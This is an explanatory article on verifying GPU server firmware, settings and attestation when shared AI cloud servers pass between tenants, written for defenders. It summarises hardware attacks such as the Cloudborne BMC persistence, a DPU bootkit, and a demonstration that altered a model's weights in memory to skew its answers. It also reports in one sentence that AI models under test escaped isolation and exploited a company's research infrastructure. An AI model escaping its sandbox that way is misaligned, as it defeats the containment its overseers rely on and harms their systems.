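# Verifying GPU firmware and configuration between tenants in shared AI clouds

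## What a new tenant inherits from the last one

Companies that train or run large AI models often rent the computers to do it. A cloud operator owns servers full of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once, and rents each server to one customer after another. A tenant is a customer, team or single training run that has a server to itself for a period, and a handoff happens when the server passes to the next tenant. Verifying firmware and configuration at the handoff means confirming that the server's low-level software and settings are the ones the operator approved, and keeping evidence that someone else can check.

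Deleting the old tenant's files is not enough to clean a GPU server, which contains many small computers besides the one the tenant logs in to. Each runs firmware, which is software stored on a device that runs the device itself, below the operating system. A tenant with deep enough access can alter some of it. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide from the dominant maker of these GPUs, tells operators to wipe memory and erase local drives between tenants, and to make sure that "all firmware across all devices is in a known good state". There are established ways to wipe memory and erase drives. Firmware is harder to check because there is a lot of it, and because the easy way to inspect a device is to read a version number that the suspect firmware itself supplies.

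### The parts of an eight-GPU server

A training server commonly has eight GPUs. Its one or two host processors run the operating system and everything else the tenant normally deals with. When the power comes on, these processors first run the UEFI firmware, the successor to the PC BIOS, from a flash chip on the motherboard. The firmware sets up the hardware and starts the operating system. The same chip holds settings, such as the order in which the machine tries its boot devices.

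A server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that stays on while the rest of the server is off. Operators use it to control the server remotely. NVIDIA's *BMC and Out of Band Setup* requires a BMC to perform functions such as switching the power, setting the boot order, turning Secure Boot on or off and installing firmware, so whoever controls the BMC can undo many of the host's protections. In *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware*, Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security, describes flaws in the BMC firmware of NVIDIA's DGX servers that could have let a remote attacker install a lasting backdoor with control over all the software on the machine.

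A data processing unit (DPU), such as NVIDIA's BlueField, is a network card with its own processors and operating system. Operators use it to keep tenants' network traffic apart. In the "zero trust" arrangement that NVIDIA describes for rented physical servers, the DPU appears to the host as an ordinary network card, and software on the host cannot access its management functions. This protects the network from the tenant, but it makes the operator rely heavily on the DPU. A DPU can also access the host's memory. NVIDIA's DOCA Argus service, for example, runs on the DPU and examines the host's live memory for signs of intrusion. A hostile program on the DPU would start with similar access.

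Additional network cards connect the GPUs to GPUs in other servers. In BlueField Astra, a newer NVIDIA design, the DPU also manages these cards. NVIDIA says this stops tenants from bypassing or altering the operator's network policies.

Each GPU board has a flash chip that holds the VBIOS, the firmware that initialises the GPU. The GPU also contains several small controllers with their own firmware. One of them, the GPU System Processor, receives its firmware from the driver each time the driver starts. The GPU's memory holds the model while it runs. Separate switch chips (NVIDIA's are called NVSwitches) carry data between the eight GPUs much faster than a network could, and they also run firmware.

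The table gives the position on a server without special lockdown. Operators can narrow the third column, and careful ones do.

| Part | What it stores | Who can write to it | After an operating system reinstall | After a power cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local drives | Operating system, drivers, tenant files; each drive also has firmware | Host administrator | New system and drivers; other drives and drive firmware can stay as they were | All remains |
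| Host processors and UEFI | UEFI code, boot order, Secure Boot keys and switch | Operator through the BMC; host administrator within the board maker's limits | All remains | All remains |
| BMC | Firmware, accounts, network settings, logs | Operator over the management network; host administrator through a local interface, if it is open | All remains | Firmware, accounts and settings remain |
| DPU | Operating system, several kinds of firmware, network isolation rules | Operator over the management network; host administrator, if the DPU is not in a restricted mode | All remains | Firmware and stored settings remain |
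| Network cards | Firmware and stored settings | Host administrator with the maker's tools, unless the operator reserves control | All remains | All remains |
| GPUs | VBIOS and some mode settings in flash; controller firmware and model data in working memory | Host administrator, though recent data-centre GPUs run only firmware with NVIDIA's signature | Flash contents remain; driver-supplied firmware changes with the driver | Flash contents remain; working memory clears |
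| GPU switches | Firmware in flash; routes between GPUs in working memory | Whoever runs the switch management software | Firmware remains | Firmware remains; management software sets the routes again |

Reinstalling the operating system addresses only part of one row in the table. Cutting the power clears leftover model data from working memory but leaves nearly everything else in place. The table is also incomplete, because a single AI server can carry components from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware, as Eclypsium points out.

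Even a tenant with permission to write firmware can't always install whatever they want, because many of these devices check the maker's signature before they run new firmware. A tenant who wants to leave something behind may have to install an old, genuine version with a known security hole, or change a setting. Checking signatures alone would not catch either.

### Firmware, drivers and configuration

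Firmware stays with the device when the operating system is reinstalled. A driver, the software that lets programs use the device, is part of the operating system on the drive, so a reinstall replaces it. Configuration is the group of settings that control how firmware and drivers behave, such as whether Secure Boot is on, whether a GPU's memory corrects its own errors, or which regions of host memory an attached device may read and write. Even if all of a server's firmware is the approved version, one setting can leave it open to attack. The operator's baseline, the state it accepts for a given kind of server, therefore has to cover settings as well as firmware versions.

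A server can depart from its baseline without anyone intending harm. NVIDIA's *What is NICo?* lists "firmware and configuration drift across mixed hardware generations" among the problems that operators face without purpose-built tools. NICo is NVIDIA Infra Controller, open-source software that prepares, cleans and reassigns physical GPU servers. A tenant may also have switched off a protection for speed and forgotten about it, which leaves the next tenant as exposed as if it had been done maliciously.

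The division also affects who is responsible. NVIDIA's *Scope and Boundaries* assigns firmware management to NICo and leaves everything beyond the boot handoff, the point at which firmware passes control to the operating system, to other software. That includes the GPU driver. A clean report from the firmware tool therefore doesn't cover the driver, which is the responsibility of another team or the tenant.

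### How much a tenant can change

A tenant who rents a whole physical server ("bare metal") is the administrator of the real host and can run firmware tools, load any driver and try every local interface to the BMC and the network cards. The operator can restrict some of this access. According to NVIDIA's *FAQs* on NICo, the software closes the host's local route to the BMC on servers that support such a lock. The same page describes a permitted network layout in which the host and its BMC share a subnet. In that layout, the operator has to separate them in the network itself.

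A virtual machine with a GPU passed through gives the tenant narrower access. The hypervisor, the operator's software that divides a server into virtual machines, blocks access to the host's UEFI firmware, BMC and DPU but gives the tenant direct use of one or more GPUs. The tenant installs a driver and sends the GPU commands, so they can reach its settings and any weakness in its firmware. After the tenant leaves, the GPU is therefore the component most likely to have been tampered with. The other components are safe only while the hypervisor and the devices behind it keep the tenant out, which they sometimes fail to do. For example, Cyber Security News reported on a July 2026 NVIDIA bulletin about a flaw in the BlueField-3 DPU, with a severity score of 9.0, that could let a virtual machine user run their own code.

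A tenant in a shared container, a packaged program with a restricted view of the system, works on top of the operator's own operating system and GPU driver. A tenant with a GPU slice, a fixed share of one GPU's processors and memory, is in a similar position because the operator decides how to divide the GPU. Such tenants can alter very little outside their own files without first breaking out of their isolation. But NVIDIA warns that process-based isolation of this kind may be less robust than the isolation between virtual machines, and Eclypsium cites a flaw in a widely used container toolkit that put shared GPU infrastructure at risk across the major cloud providers.

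NVIDIA rates bare metal as the best isolation for a tenant, because it removes neighbours from the machine and reduces the operator's access. NVIDIA also rates it as the most expensive option, partly because of the cleaning between tenants. Bare metal also leaves the most to check when a rental ends. The first design principle in NVIDIA's *Overview* of NICo is "The machine is untrustworthy."

### From power-on to a verdict

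The checks depend on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns any file into a short value of fixed length, and even the smallest change to the file gives an unrelated value. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into a value that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 value as a given one, so the value identifies exactly which file is present. A digital signature proves who approved a file, because only the holder of a private key can produce it for that file and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

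Suppose an operator has approved version 7 of a server's UEFI firmware, but an earlier tenant has put back version 5, a genuine release with a known vulnerability. The server has no protection against downgrades. The operator then turns it on with a fresh operating system.

1. Fixed code in the host processor runs first. It is the root of trust: nothing checks it, and every later check assumes that it is correct. It verifies the manufacturer's signature on the UEFI firmware. Version 5 is a real release, so the signature is valid and the start continues.
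2. Before version 5 runs, the fixed code also computes its hash and sends it to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records such values.
3. The UEFI firmware does the same for the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and the bootloader for the operating system's core. Each stage checks and records the next before passing control to it.
4. The verifier, a service on another machine, sends the server a nonce, a fresh random number. The TPM returns a report that contains its recorded values and the nonce, with a signature made by a key that stays inside the chip.
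5. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it has just sent, and compares the values with the reference values for version 7. The first one differs. The verdict is a failure, and the operator keeps the server back.

The signature checks in this sequence are secure boot, which stops a machine from running code that no approved party has signed. The recording is measured boot, which doesn't block any code. NVIDIA describes it as an audit trail, useful for detecting when someone has compromised the secure boot policies or the signing keys. In the example, the audit trail revealed the problem even though the keys had not been compromised. The exchange with the verifier is remote attestation. Without the nonce, a compromised server could send a good report it had saved from last month.

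The TPM does not keep a plain list that malicious software could edit. It holds registers, which start from a fixed value when the machine starts, and the only thing software can do to one of them in normal operation is extend it:

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by the new hash)

The register's final value depends on every hash and their order. Version 5 may have a vulnerability that lets an attacker take over the rest of the boot, but its hash is already in the register by then, and nothing that runs later can remove it. This works only because the fixed code made the first measurement. On a machine where the UEFI firmware measures itself, an altered version could supply the hash of a good one.

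Secure Boot alone would have passed this server, and it can also be bypassed. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a critical flaw that can do this. AI models at the two companies found the flaw independently, and firmware updates for it were still rolling out in December 2026.

An attestation verdict can be used to protect a model as well as to hold a server back. NVIDIA describes systems that release the key to an encrypted model only after attestation succeeds, so a machine in the wrong state never holds a readable copy. NVIDIA advises operators to apply secure and measured boot to every data-centre processor that runs an operating system, including BMCs and DPUs. The verdict covers the software that a machine loaded at startup, and the measurement registers do not record later changes to memory.

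### Who might have altered the server

An earlier tenant is the obvious suspect in firmware tampering, having had legitimate access and perhaps administrator rights for months. They could be trying to spy on the next tenant or sabotage their work. The Cloudborne case of 2019, in which a change to a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) remained after a customer's rental ended, showed that the risk is real in practice.

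An outsider who takes over a tenant's account has that tenant's powers and leaves the same sort of traces. Breaking into the operator's management network is much worse, because the intruder can then reach the BMCs and DPUs of many servers at once, along with the tools the operator uses to clean and check them. If the verifier is on that network, its results are also doubtful.

Some tenants also have to treat the operator, or a dishonest employee of it, as a possible adversary. The operator runs the hypervisor and the BMC and can read or change a great deal. These tenants cannot rely on the operator's assurance that a server is clean, so they need signed reports from the hardware and a verifier that the operator does not control. Confidential computing mode is designed for this situation. It encrypts a tenant's work, isolates it from the operator's software, and supports attestation. *NVIDIA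 GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) traces confidential computing from CPUs to GPUs, where NVIDIA introduced it with its Hopper generation.

The workload itself can be the adversary. According to OpenAI, AI models under test in July 2026 got around their isolation through a flaw in a software package service, then exploited the company's internal research infrastructure.

### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

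An attacker who compromises a BMC or DPU may be able to affect a tenant's model, even though the model runs on the GPUs. On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced a demonstration, made in partnership with NVIDIA, that compromised infrastructure can change a model's reasoning without being detected by conventional security tools. CNN brought the news to the public in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026).

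The attack went through the server's DPU or BMC. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the CNN report, the attacker must already have access to one of those two devices, and the relevant protective settings must be off. An attacker with access to the DPU can then read and change code and data in the host's memory.

The researchers changed the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes both examples. In one, the researchers altered weights remotely, and the model's estimated probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan rose. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium says the change takes under a minute and the user sees no sign of it.

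Checking the model file would not have helped. According to research quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a sufficiently privileged component can alter the model in memory after normal verification, leaving an "integrity gap" between the file that passed and the model in use. Small changes can be enough to ruin a model. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, cites University of Toronto researchers who cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. The Eclypsium examples are in a way more worrying, because a model that fails on almost everything gets noticed.

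An attacker might gain control of the DPU through its boot process. In an earlier conference abstract from Eclypsium, *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael report that they bypassed secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and built the first known DPU bootkit, malicious code that runs before the device's operating system. They then attacked the host's memory from the DPU. The abstract does not specify what access the bypass requires. An attacker may not need to compromise the DPU, because according to Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, the easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

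The October result is credible, but the attack assumed that memory access protections were off, so the result is not evidence that it would succeed with them on. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the result at CNN's request and, Kalaycı writes, found it sound enough to take seriously. NVIDIA's spokesperson said, in the report by 何, that the industry already knew of such hypothetical scenarios and that strong memory access protections effectively block this route. That is compatible with Eclypsium's position that the scenario is not unique to NVIDIA's hardware and that the value of such controls depends on how operators configure and use them. The memory access settings are therefore worth checking on every server at handoff, along with the firmware versions.

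Both companies sell products in this market. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure* describes a platform that verifies GPUs, servers and BMCs for operators, and NVIDIA sells DPUs and DOCA Argus, its DPU-based threat detection. Eclypsium gains if operators worry about this layer. NVIDIA has reasons both to encourage that worry and to play it down, since it sells security products but the demonstration took place on its own platform.

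The demonstration also did not include a handoff, in which one tenant plants something, the operator cleans the server and a second tenant receives false answers. Altered weights in memory would disappear when the power went off. Altered DPU or BMC firmware could remain and change the next model's weights, but that is an inference from where those devices keep their firmware, and the October work did not test it.

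## Setting the known-good baseline

The attack that Eclypsium demonstrated in October 2026 required the server's memory access protections to be off. At handoff, an operator can notice that such a protection is off only if the baseline, a record of the server's correct settings, already lists that protection as on. Any mistake in the baseline carries over into every later check.

### What a baseline records

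A baseline starts with a description of the expected hardware. NICo keeps one for each kind of server and checks each machine against it on arrival and again after each tenant leaves. According to NVIDIA's *SKU Validation*, the check covers the maker and model of the motherboard, the processors, the GPUs and their memory size, the memory modules, and the capacity and slot of each drive. NVIDIA's list doesn't include network cards. A server with a missing GPU fails the check, but one whose GPU has been replaced with another of the same model passes, because the check doesn't compare serial numbers. An operator who wants to detect swapped parts needs a separate record of serial numbers.

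The list of firmware versions is long. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* covers one model of eight-GPU server, and its version tables have 25 rows, including power supplies, drives from three makers and the small chips that refresh signals between boards. The TPM row has four version numbers. The versions also differ between models. NVIDIA lists the same ConnectX-7 network card firmware for four of its current systems, but four different UEFI versions.

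NICo automates part of this. According to NVIDIA's *Key Capabilities*, it records UEFI and BMC versions, updates servers that don't match the baseline, and manages the DPU's firmware. That description omits most of the 25 rows, so the operator needs other tools for them.

The baseline also needs a GPU driver version, even where bare-metal tenants install their own driver. The operator checks the GPU using a driver that includes part of the GPU's firmware.

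The baseline also includes settings. NVIDIA's *Hardware Prerequisites* for NICo calls for Secure Boot and the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of memory a device can reach. NVIDIA also tells operators to leave SR-IOV off unless they use it. The other values in this table are ones a careful operator would normally choose.

| Setting | Usual baseline value | Effect of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
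| Secure Boot | On, with an approved list of keys | Unsigned code can run as the machine starts |
| Memory access protection (IOMMU) | On | A DPU or other device can read and change the host's memory |
| GPU memory error correction (ECC) | On | Flipped bits stay in the model's weights |
| Debug state | Off on every device | Someone may be able to inspect or alter a device's internals |
| Confidential computing mode | Whatever the tenant has ordered | If off, the operator's software can reach the tenant's work |
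| GPU slicing | Off, or a fixed layout | The tenant gets less of the GPU than expected, or shares it |
| SR-IOV, which makes one network card appear as several | Off unless the operator uses it | The host has extra virtual network cards that nobody is watching |

Settings and firmware versions depend on each other. For example, NVIDIA specifies a particular VBIOS release for running one Blackwell GPU inside a confidential virtual machine, so an operator who sells that mode must also approve that release.

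### Version numbers and signed measurements

Operators can quickly collect firmware version numbers from thousands of servers and use them to find honest mistakes such as a missed update. But version numbers are poor evidence that firmware hasn't been tampered with, because the suspect firmware reports them itself.

A signed measurement is harder to fake than a version number, since the firmware under test shouldn't be able to reach the signing key. The version number is still useful for finding the right reference value. If an attacker alters a VBIOS and makes it report an approved version, the verifier looks up the hashes for that version and finds that they don't match the signed measurement.

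For some parts, the best available reference may be a version number. NVIDIA's (2026) release notes for version 1.3.6 of its GB200 rack software list reference-value files for most of the firmware, but none for the power shelves or the switch trays' CPLDs (small programmable chips). The baseline should show which parts have signed measurements so that an auditor can tell how strong each result is.

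### Where reference values come from

The maker of a device knows what its firmware should look like, so the maker's signed manifest is the obvious source for the firmware baseline. NVIDIA generates its GPU manifests when it builds each driver and VBIOS, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its manifest service. A check against such a manifest catches any altered image. But it would wrongly accept an old release with a known security hole, because that release has a genuine manifest too. It would also accept malicious code inserted before the maker signed the release.

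Manifests can also be incomplete or missing. For the root-of-trust chips on its boards, NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value, so a change that affects only such a measurement goes unnoticed. A prospective buyer reported in *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, that an H200 VBIOS version was missing from the service. A verifier can't pass a GPU whose VBIOS has no manifest, even if the firmware is genuine.

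For software that the operator builds or selects, such as an operating system image, the operator can review the image, compute its hash and store that as the reference value. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a form for documenting confidential computing systems, takes this approach, requiring the virtual machine image's hash to be on the list of reference values before the system releases a production key. This method rejects any image the operator has not approved, including a vendor's genuine releases. It does not detect problems the reviewers missed, so a bad setting in an approved image will pass on every server.

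Computing reference values for firmware is harder. Vendors often ship several pieces of firmware in one package, and the hash of the package differs from the hashes the devices compute. The operator would have to know exactly which bytes each device measures.

The remaining option, called trust on first use, is to start a machine that the operator assumes is clean, record its measurements, and require the same values from then on. NICo does this for the host's startup. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* explains that the recorded values apply to every machine with the same maker, model and BIOS version, and that administrators can have NICo approve new values automatically. Trust on first use needs no help from the vendor and catches later changes to anything it measures, but it accepts anything that was already wrong when the measurements were recorded.

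NVIDIA's example shows how that could happen. To explain the TPM's registers, NVIDIA prints the log of a Dell server that started with Secure Boot and memory access protection both off. If an operator used that server as its reference, other servers with both protections off would pass, and a server with Secure Boot on would fail.

An operator can lower this risk by reinstalling the vendor's firmware before recording the baseline, checking the settings by hand, and comparing machines from different deliveries. Matching values are reassuring but not conclusive, since a whole batch can have the same fault.

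The list of parts often comes from trust on first use too. NVIDIA recommends generating it from a "known good machine". NICo has an optional setting that generates a missing list from the first server that needs it. If that server arrived without one of its GPUs, the faulty configuration could become the standard for the rest. Another option keeps servers that fail the hardware comparison available to tenants and only logs the failure. A tenant or auditor should ask about both settings.

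Most operators will use vendor manifests where they exist, their own hashes for the operating system, and recorded values for the rest.

### Manifest formats

A reference integrity manifest (RIM) is a signed file of reference values. The Trusted Computing Group, which standardised the TPM, sets out the required contents in its *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model*. A RIM must identify its issuer and the component it describes, list the expected measurements, and include protection against alteration, such as a signature. NVIDIA uses two RIM formats.

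Manifests for GPU drivers and VBIOS are SWID (software identification) tags, which are XML files. The example in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* lists the manufacturer, GPU product and driver version (590.16), then numbered measurements, each with its expected SHA-384 hash, and finally the signature and its certificates. The driver and the VBIOS have separate manifests, so a verifier needs two files to check one GPU.

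For network devices, NVIDIA uses CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest), a compact binary format. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a CoRIM file as a container for one or more descriptions. A description of hardware or firmware, called a CoMID (concise module identifier), names a component and gives its expected values, which can be hashes, version numbers or flags for states such as debug mode. If a flag is absent, the state is unknown, so a verifier should not treat a missing debug flag as evidence that debugging is off.

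CoRIM is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Version 12 appeared in November 2026, while NVIDIA's network devices follow version 06, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Because of this gap, two obsolete markers had to be removed from one of NVIDIA's 2025 files before a standard tool could display its contents, as described on an IETF wiki page.

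### Finding and checking a manifest

NVIDIA publishes its manifests through an online service. A verifier uses it in four steps.

1. The verifier takes the product and version that the device reports and forms an identifier from them. The pattern for drivers, in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, is a fixed prefix followed by the product and the version, as in NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05. Identifiers for VBIOS manifests use board numbers.
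2. It requests the manifest with that identifier. The reply includes the manifest, its format and the date of its last update.
3. It checks the manifest's signature, follows the certificates up to an NVIDIA root certificate that it already trusts, and asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
4. It compares the reference values with the device's signed measurements.

The proof that a CoRIM file came from NVIDIA is its certificate chain, which runs from NVIDIA's root through an authority for the product to the signer. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the file also contains a web link to the signer's certificate and a hash of that certificate. These don't prove the file's origin, because a forger could insert a link to their own certificate and a matching hash.

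NVIDIA hosts the service outside its customers' systems, so an intruder in an operator's network can't edit the originals. But when customers use the service for GPU attestation, NVIDIA collects their IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify their GPUs.

A valid manifest can leave out a device's settings. According to NVIDIA, the manifest for the ConnectX-7 network card contains a version number for the measurement format and hashes of four firmware stages, but nothing that covers the card's settings. The manifest for the newer ConnectX-8 does include a hash of firmware configuration, according to NVIDIA's list of that card's measurements. An operator with ConnectX-7 cards has to record and check their settings some other way.

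Manifests leave out serial numbers, network addresses and other values that belong to a single device. If a serial number went into a measurement, the hash would be different on every device, and NVIDIA would have to publish a manifest for each one it sold. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* limits the published values to those that stay the same across machines and configurations. CoRIM allows values for an individual device, so an operator could write its own manifest for a single server.

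Some Hopper GPUs have had a faulty memory channel permanently switched off, a legitimate repair that changes the hardware's measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change, and NVIDIA warns that these healthy GPUs can fail attestation because of it. An operator who keeps repair records can distinguish such a case from tampering much faster.

### Why 64 combinations should be two

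NVIDIA lists six kinds of firmware for the part of a DGX B200 that holds the GPUs: the VBIOS, the NVSwitch firmware, and firmware for a management controller, a root-of-trust chip, a programmable chip and the signal-refreshing chips. Suppose an operator has approved an old and a new version of each. If any version can go with any other, the number of possible combinations is

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64

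Probably no one has tested all 64, and mixed versions have caused trouble in real products. NVIDIA's GPU driver release notes, *Version 580.126.16(Linux)*, state that the driver fails to start on certain Hopper GPUs with an older VBIOS. New firmware for ConnectX cards needs a 2023 Microsoft certificate in the server's Secure Boot list, according to NVIDIA's *Changes in This Release*, so an operator who updates the card but not the list can break startup.

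Vendors deal with this by testing one set of versions together and releasing it as a bundle. If the operator approves only the old and new bundles, each as a complete set, there are two combinations to approve instead of 64. The GB200 release lists the tested versions of everything from the GPU driver to the power shelves. It lists only one supported upgrade or downgrade path, between 1.3.6 and 1.3.2.

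A newer version from the same vendor may not belong in the bundle. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX 6 Family Firmware Release Notes* (2026) tells customers with "GB/B" systems to use their designated package instead of that release. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* (2026) lists the GB200 and GB300 releases that NVIDIA tested with the card's firmware. Operators should also be careful with general compatibility lists. For NICo, NVIDIA publishes BMC and UEFI versions for dozens of server models, but cautions that it tested them only in limited scenarios and that a listing does not imply certification or support.

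The verifier has to treat the bundle as a unit too. If a CoRIM file lists two acceptable hashes for each of six registers, the rules that Birkholz and colleagues set out allow any mixture of them, so the operator is accepting 64 combinations again. To allow only two combinations, the operator keeps two complete sets of values and requires all six measurements to match the same set. Otherwise, a tenant could restore the old version of one component, perhaps one with a known vulnerability, and the server would still pass.

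During an update, a server has a mixture of old and new firmware. For the switch trays in a GB200 rack, NVIDIA prescribes an order: BMC, programmable chip, root-of-trust chip, CPLDs, BIOS and finally the operating system. Six updates in a fixed order produce five intermediate mixtures. None matches the old or new bundle, so the server should fail the check and stay out of service until the update is complete. NVIDIA estimates that updating a DGX B200 takes about 85 minutes for the main tray if the updates run one after another, and about 11 minutes for the GPU tray.

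Updating a whole fleet takes much longer, because NICo schedules these updates only on servers without a tenant. Both bundles are in use in the meantime. The operator should record which bundle each server is supposed to have. Otherwise, a tenant could roll an updated server back to the complete old bundle, and the server would still pass the check.

### When to refuse a genuine version

Old firmware is sometimes safe. Release 1.3.6 for the GB200 fixed a fault that could hang the GPU driver after about 67 days of continuous running. If that fix were the only difference between the releases, an operator might reasonably keep running 1.3.2 for a one-week rental.

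A security fix calls for a stricter rule. Firmware makers can give each release a security version number, which normally rises only when a release changes something that affects security. Suppose versions 5 and 6 of a server's UEFI firmware both have security version 3, and version 7 fixes a serious vulnerability and has security version 4. If the maker sets the minimum security version to 4, a verifier rejects versions 5 and 6 even though their signatures are valid. If version 8 only adds features, it also has security version 4, so a server running either 7 or 8 passes.

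Where the maker publishes no minimum version, the operator has to read the security bulletins and set one. A sensible minimum fixes the flaws that a tenant could exploit with the access on sale, either during the rental or by leaving something behind. For a bare-metal tenant, those include most flaws in firmware that the host can reach. The operator should also refuse a driver or VBIOS whose manifest certificate NVIDIA has revoked, because revocation means that the version is no longer usable, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

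Some products also limit downgrades. NVIDIA's requirements for NICo include drives that accept only signed firmware and make rollback impossible. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier once a Hopper system in its confidential computing programme has firmware 1.8.0 or later. These limits protect the next tenant from old firmware, but they also prevent the operator from going back if a new release is faulty, so it is worth trying such a release on a few servers before making it the baseline for the fleet.

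## Cleaning and restoring a server after release

When a tenant releases a server, the operator has to restore it to the baseline before anyone else can use it. This involves more than the familiar step of wiping the drives. In 2019, a test on a commercial cloud showed that some changes to a server could survive the provider's cleaning, and some of the methods operators now use address this problem.

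### The Cloudborne case

According to Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019), a rented physical server could pass through dozens of "owners", each with direct control of the hardware. Eclypsium wanted to know whether one owner could leave something behind for the next. Its researchers chose IBM's SoftLayer cloud because hardware was easy to rent there. According to TechRadar's *Researchers compromise bare-metal cloud servers*, they then noticed that SoftLayer used Supermicro servers, which they already knew were vulnerable.

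Researchers planned to rent a server, make a small change, give the server back, and then rent the same machine from a different account. The Register (2019) reported that they found a data centre with only a few servers of one type, which improved their chances of getting the same one again.

Eclypsium's researchers installed a copy of the server's BMC firmware with one bit harmlessly flipped and added an administrator account. When they got the server back, the account was gone but the altered firmware was still there. They also found that the BMC had kept its logs and main password, so a new customer could read traces of the previous one's activity, and a previous customer might still know the password.

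In an advisory reposted in Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019), IBM accepted that a malicious customer could overwrite a server's BMC firmware and use it to attack the next customer. IBM's remedy was to reflash every BMC with factory firmware before the next customer received the server, even if the BMC already reported the current version. IBM also said it would erase the BMC's logs and generate new passwords.

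According to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*, IBM rated the flaw low severity and argued that a BMC's limited processing power and memory make such attacks difficult. Eclypsium rated it critical, with a severity score of 9.3. IBM's argument is weak, because even a slow BMC can switch the host off, change how it starts and install firmware on it.

On 26 February 2019, after reports of the reflashing, Eclypsium said it still had unauthorised access to a server in IBM's cloud, according to Tech Monitor. The reflash may have failed, or IBM may not yet have reached that server.

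Eclypsium's John Loucaides told Data Center Knowledge that what happened at IBM could happen at any cloud provider. MacSurfer's *Supermicro hardware weaknesses let researchers backdoor an IBM cloud server* describes an earlier case in which another provider failed to detect and replace modified firmware. HD Moore, a security researcher who worked on that problem, blamed KCS (keyboard controller style), a local interface between the host and its BMC.

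### NICo's release sequence

NICo closes the KCS route on servers where it can, which would make the Cloudborne test harder for a tenant to repeat. When a server has no tenant, NICo 2.1 and later can also change the BMC and UEFI passwords it manages, according to NVIDIA. This wouldn't disable an account that a tenant had added, so the operator also needs to compare the BMC's list of accounts with the baseline.

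According to NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup*, cleanup continues in the background after NICo accepts a tenant's release request, so a record that the rental has ended does not show that the server has been cleaned. Similarly, in OpenStack's *Generic NVMe driver with secure cleanup*, a design for open-source cloud software, the deletion of a virtual machine is complete before the cleaning of its drive begins.

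| Step | What it removes or checks | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Restart into the discovery image | Stops the tenant's operating system | The server restarts repeatedly, or its BMC does not respond |
| Return to the operator's network | Removes the tenant's network settings, routes and addresses | The server waits for a DPU that has not confirmed the change |
| Measure the startup, if enabled | Removes nothing; records what the server loaded | Measurements do not arrive, or do not match |
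| Erase storage | Removes the tenant's data from the drives | The server enters a failed state |
| Check the memory-overwrite setting | Confirms a request to clear the host's memory | The setting has the wrong value |
| Clear InfiniBand state | Removes the tenant's access to the network between GPU servers | An alert remains, or old access keys are still present |
| Apply pending firmware settings | Replaces settings that differ from the operator's | UEFI setup still fails after several attempts |
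| Validate inventory | Compares the server's parts with the expected list | A part is missing, or a health alert blocks the server |
| Return to the pool | Makes the server available again | The server never reaches the state called Ready |

**Restart.** The server loads the discovery image over the network. This image is a small operating system containing Scout, NICo's program for inspecting and cleaning servers. Because the image doesn't come from the server's drives, the tenant's operating system isn't involved in the cleaning. But the UEFI firmware runs first and loads the image, so a compromised version left from the tenancy could interfere with everything Scout does.

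NICo removes the previous tenant's configuration from the DPU and reconnects the server to the operator's own network. It also redirects the service that provides startup information, so the released server can't read the previous tenant's startup information. According to NVIDIA's *Day 0, Day 1, and Day 2 Lifecycle*, NICo reports the release as complete only after the DPU confirms that it has left all the tenant's networks.

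That confirmation comes from an agent on the DPU. NVIDIA's *Managed Host State Diagrams* states that NICo uses the versions and health that the agents report and does not independently verify what the hardware forwards. This is reasonable for catching a failed update, but the confirmation provides little assurance if the tenant has compromised the DPU.

After a server is released, NICo can compare its boot measurements with approved values, but attestation is off by default. Operators can also run attestation in a permissive mode, in which a mismatch does not by itself stop the server.

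NVIDIA's lifecycle overview lists attestation after the erasure steps, but the detailed sequence puts it before them. In that order, attestation records the server's state as the tenant left it, which is useful evidence against the tenant. However, the later steps can change firmware settings, and the documented sequence has no second measurement before the server returns to the pool. An operator who wants evidence of the server's state for the next tenant has to measure it again after those steps.

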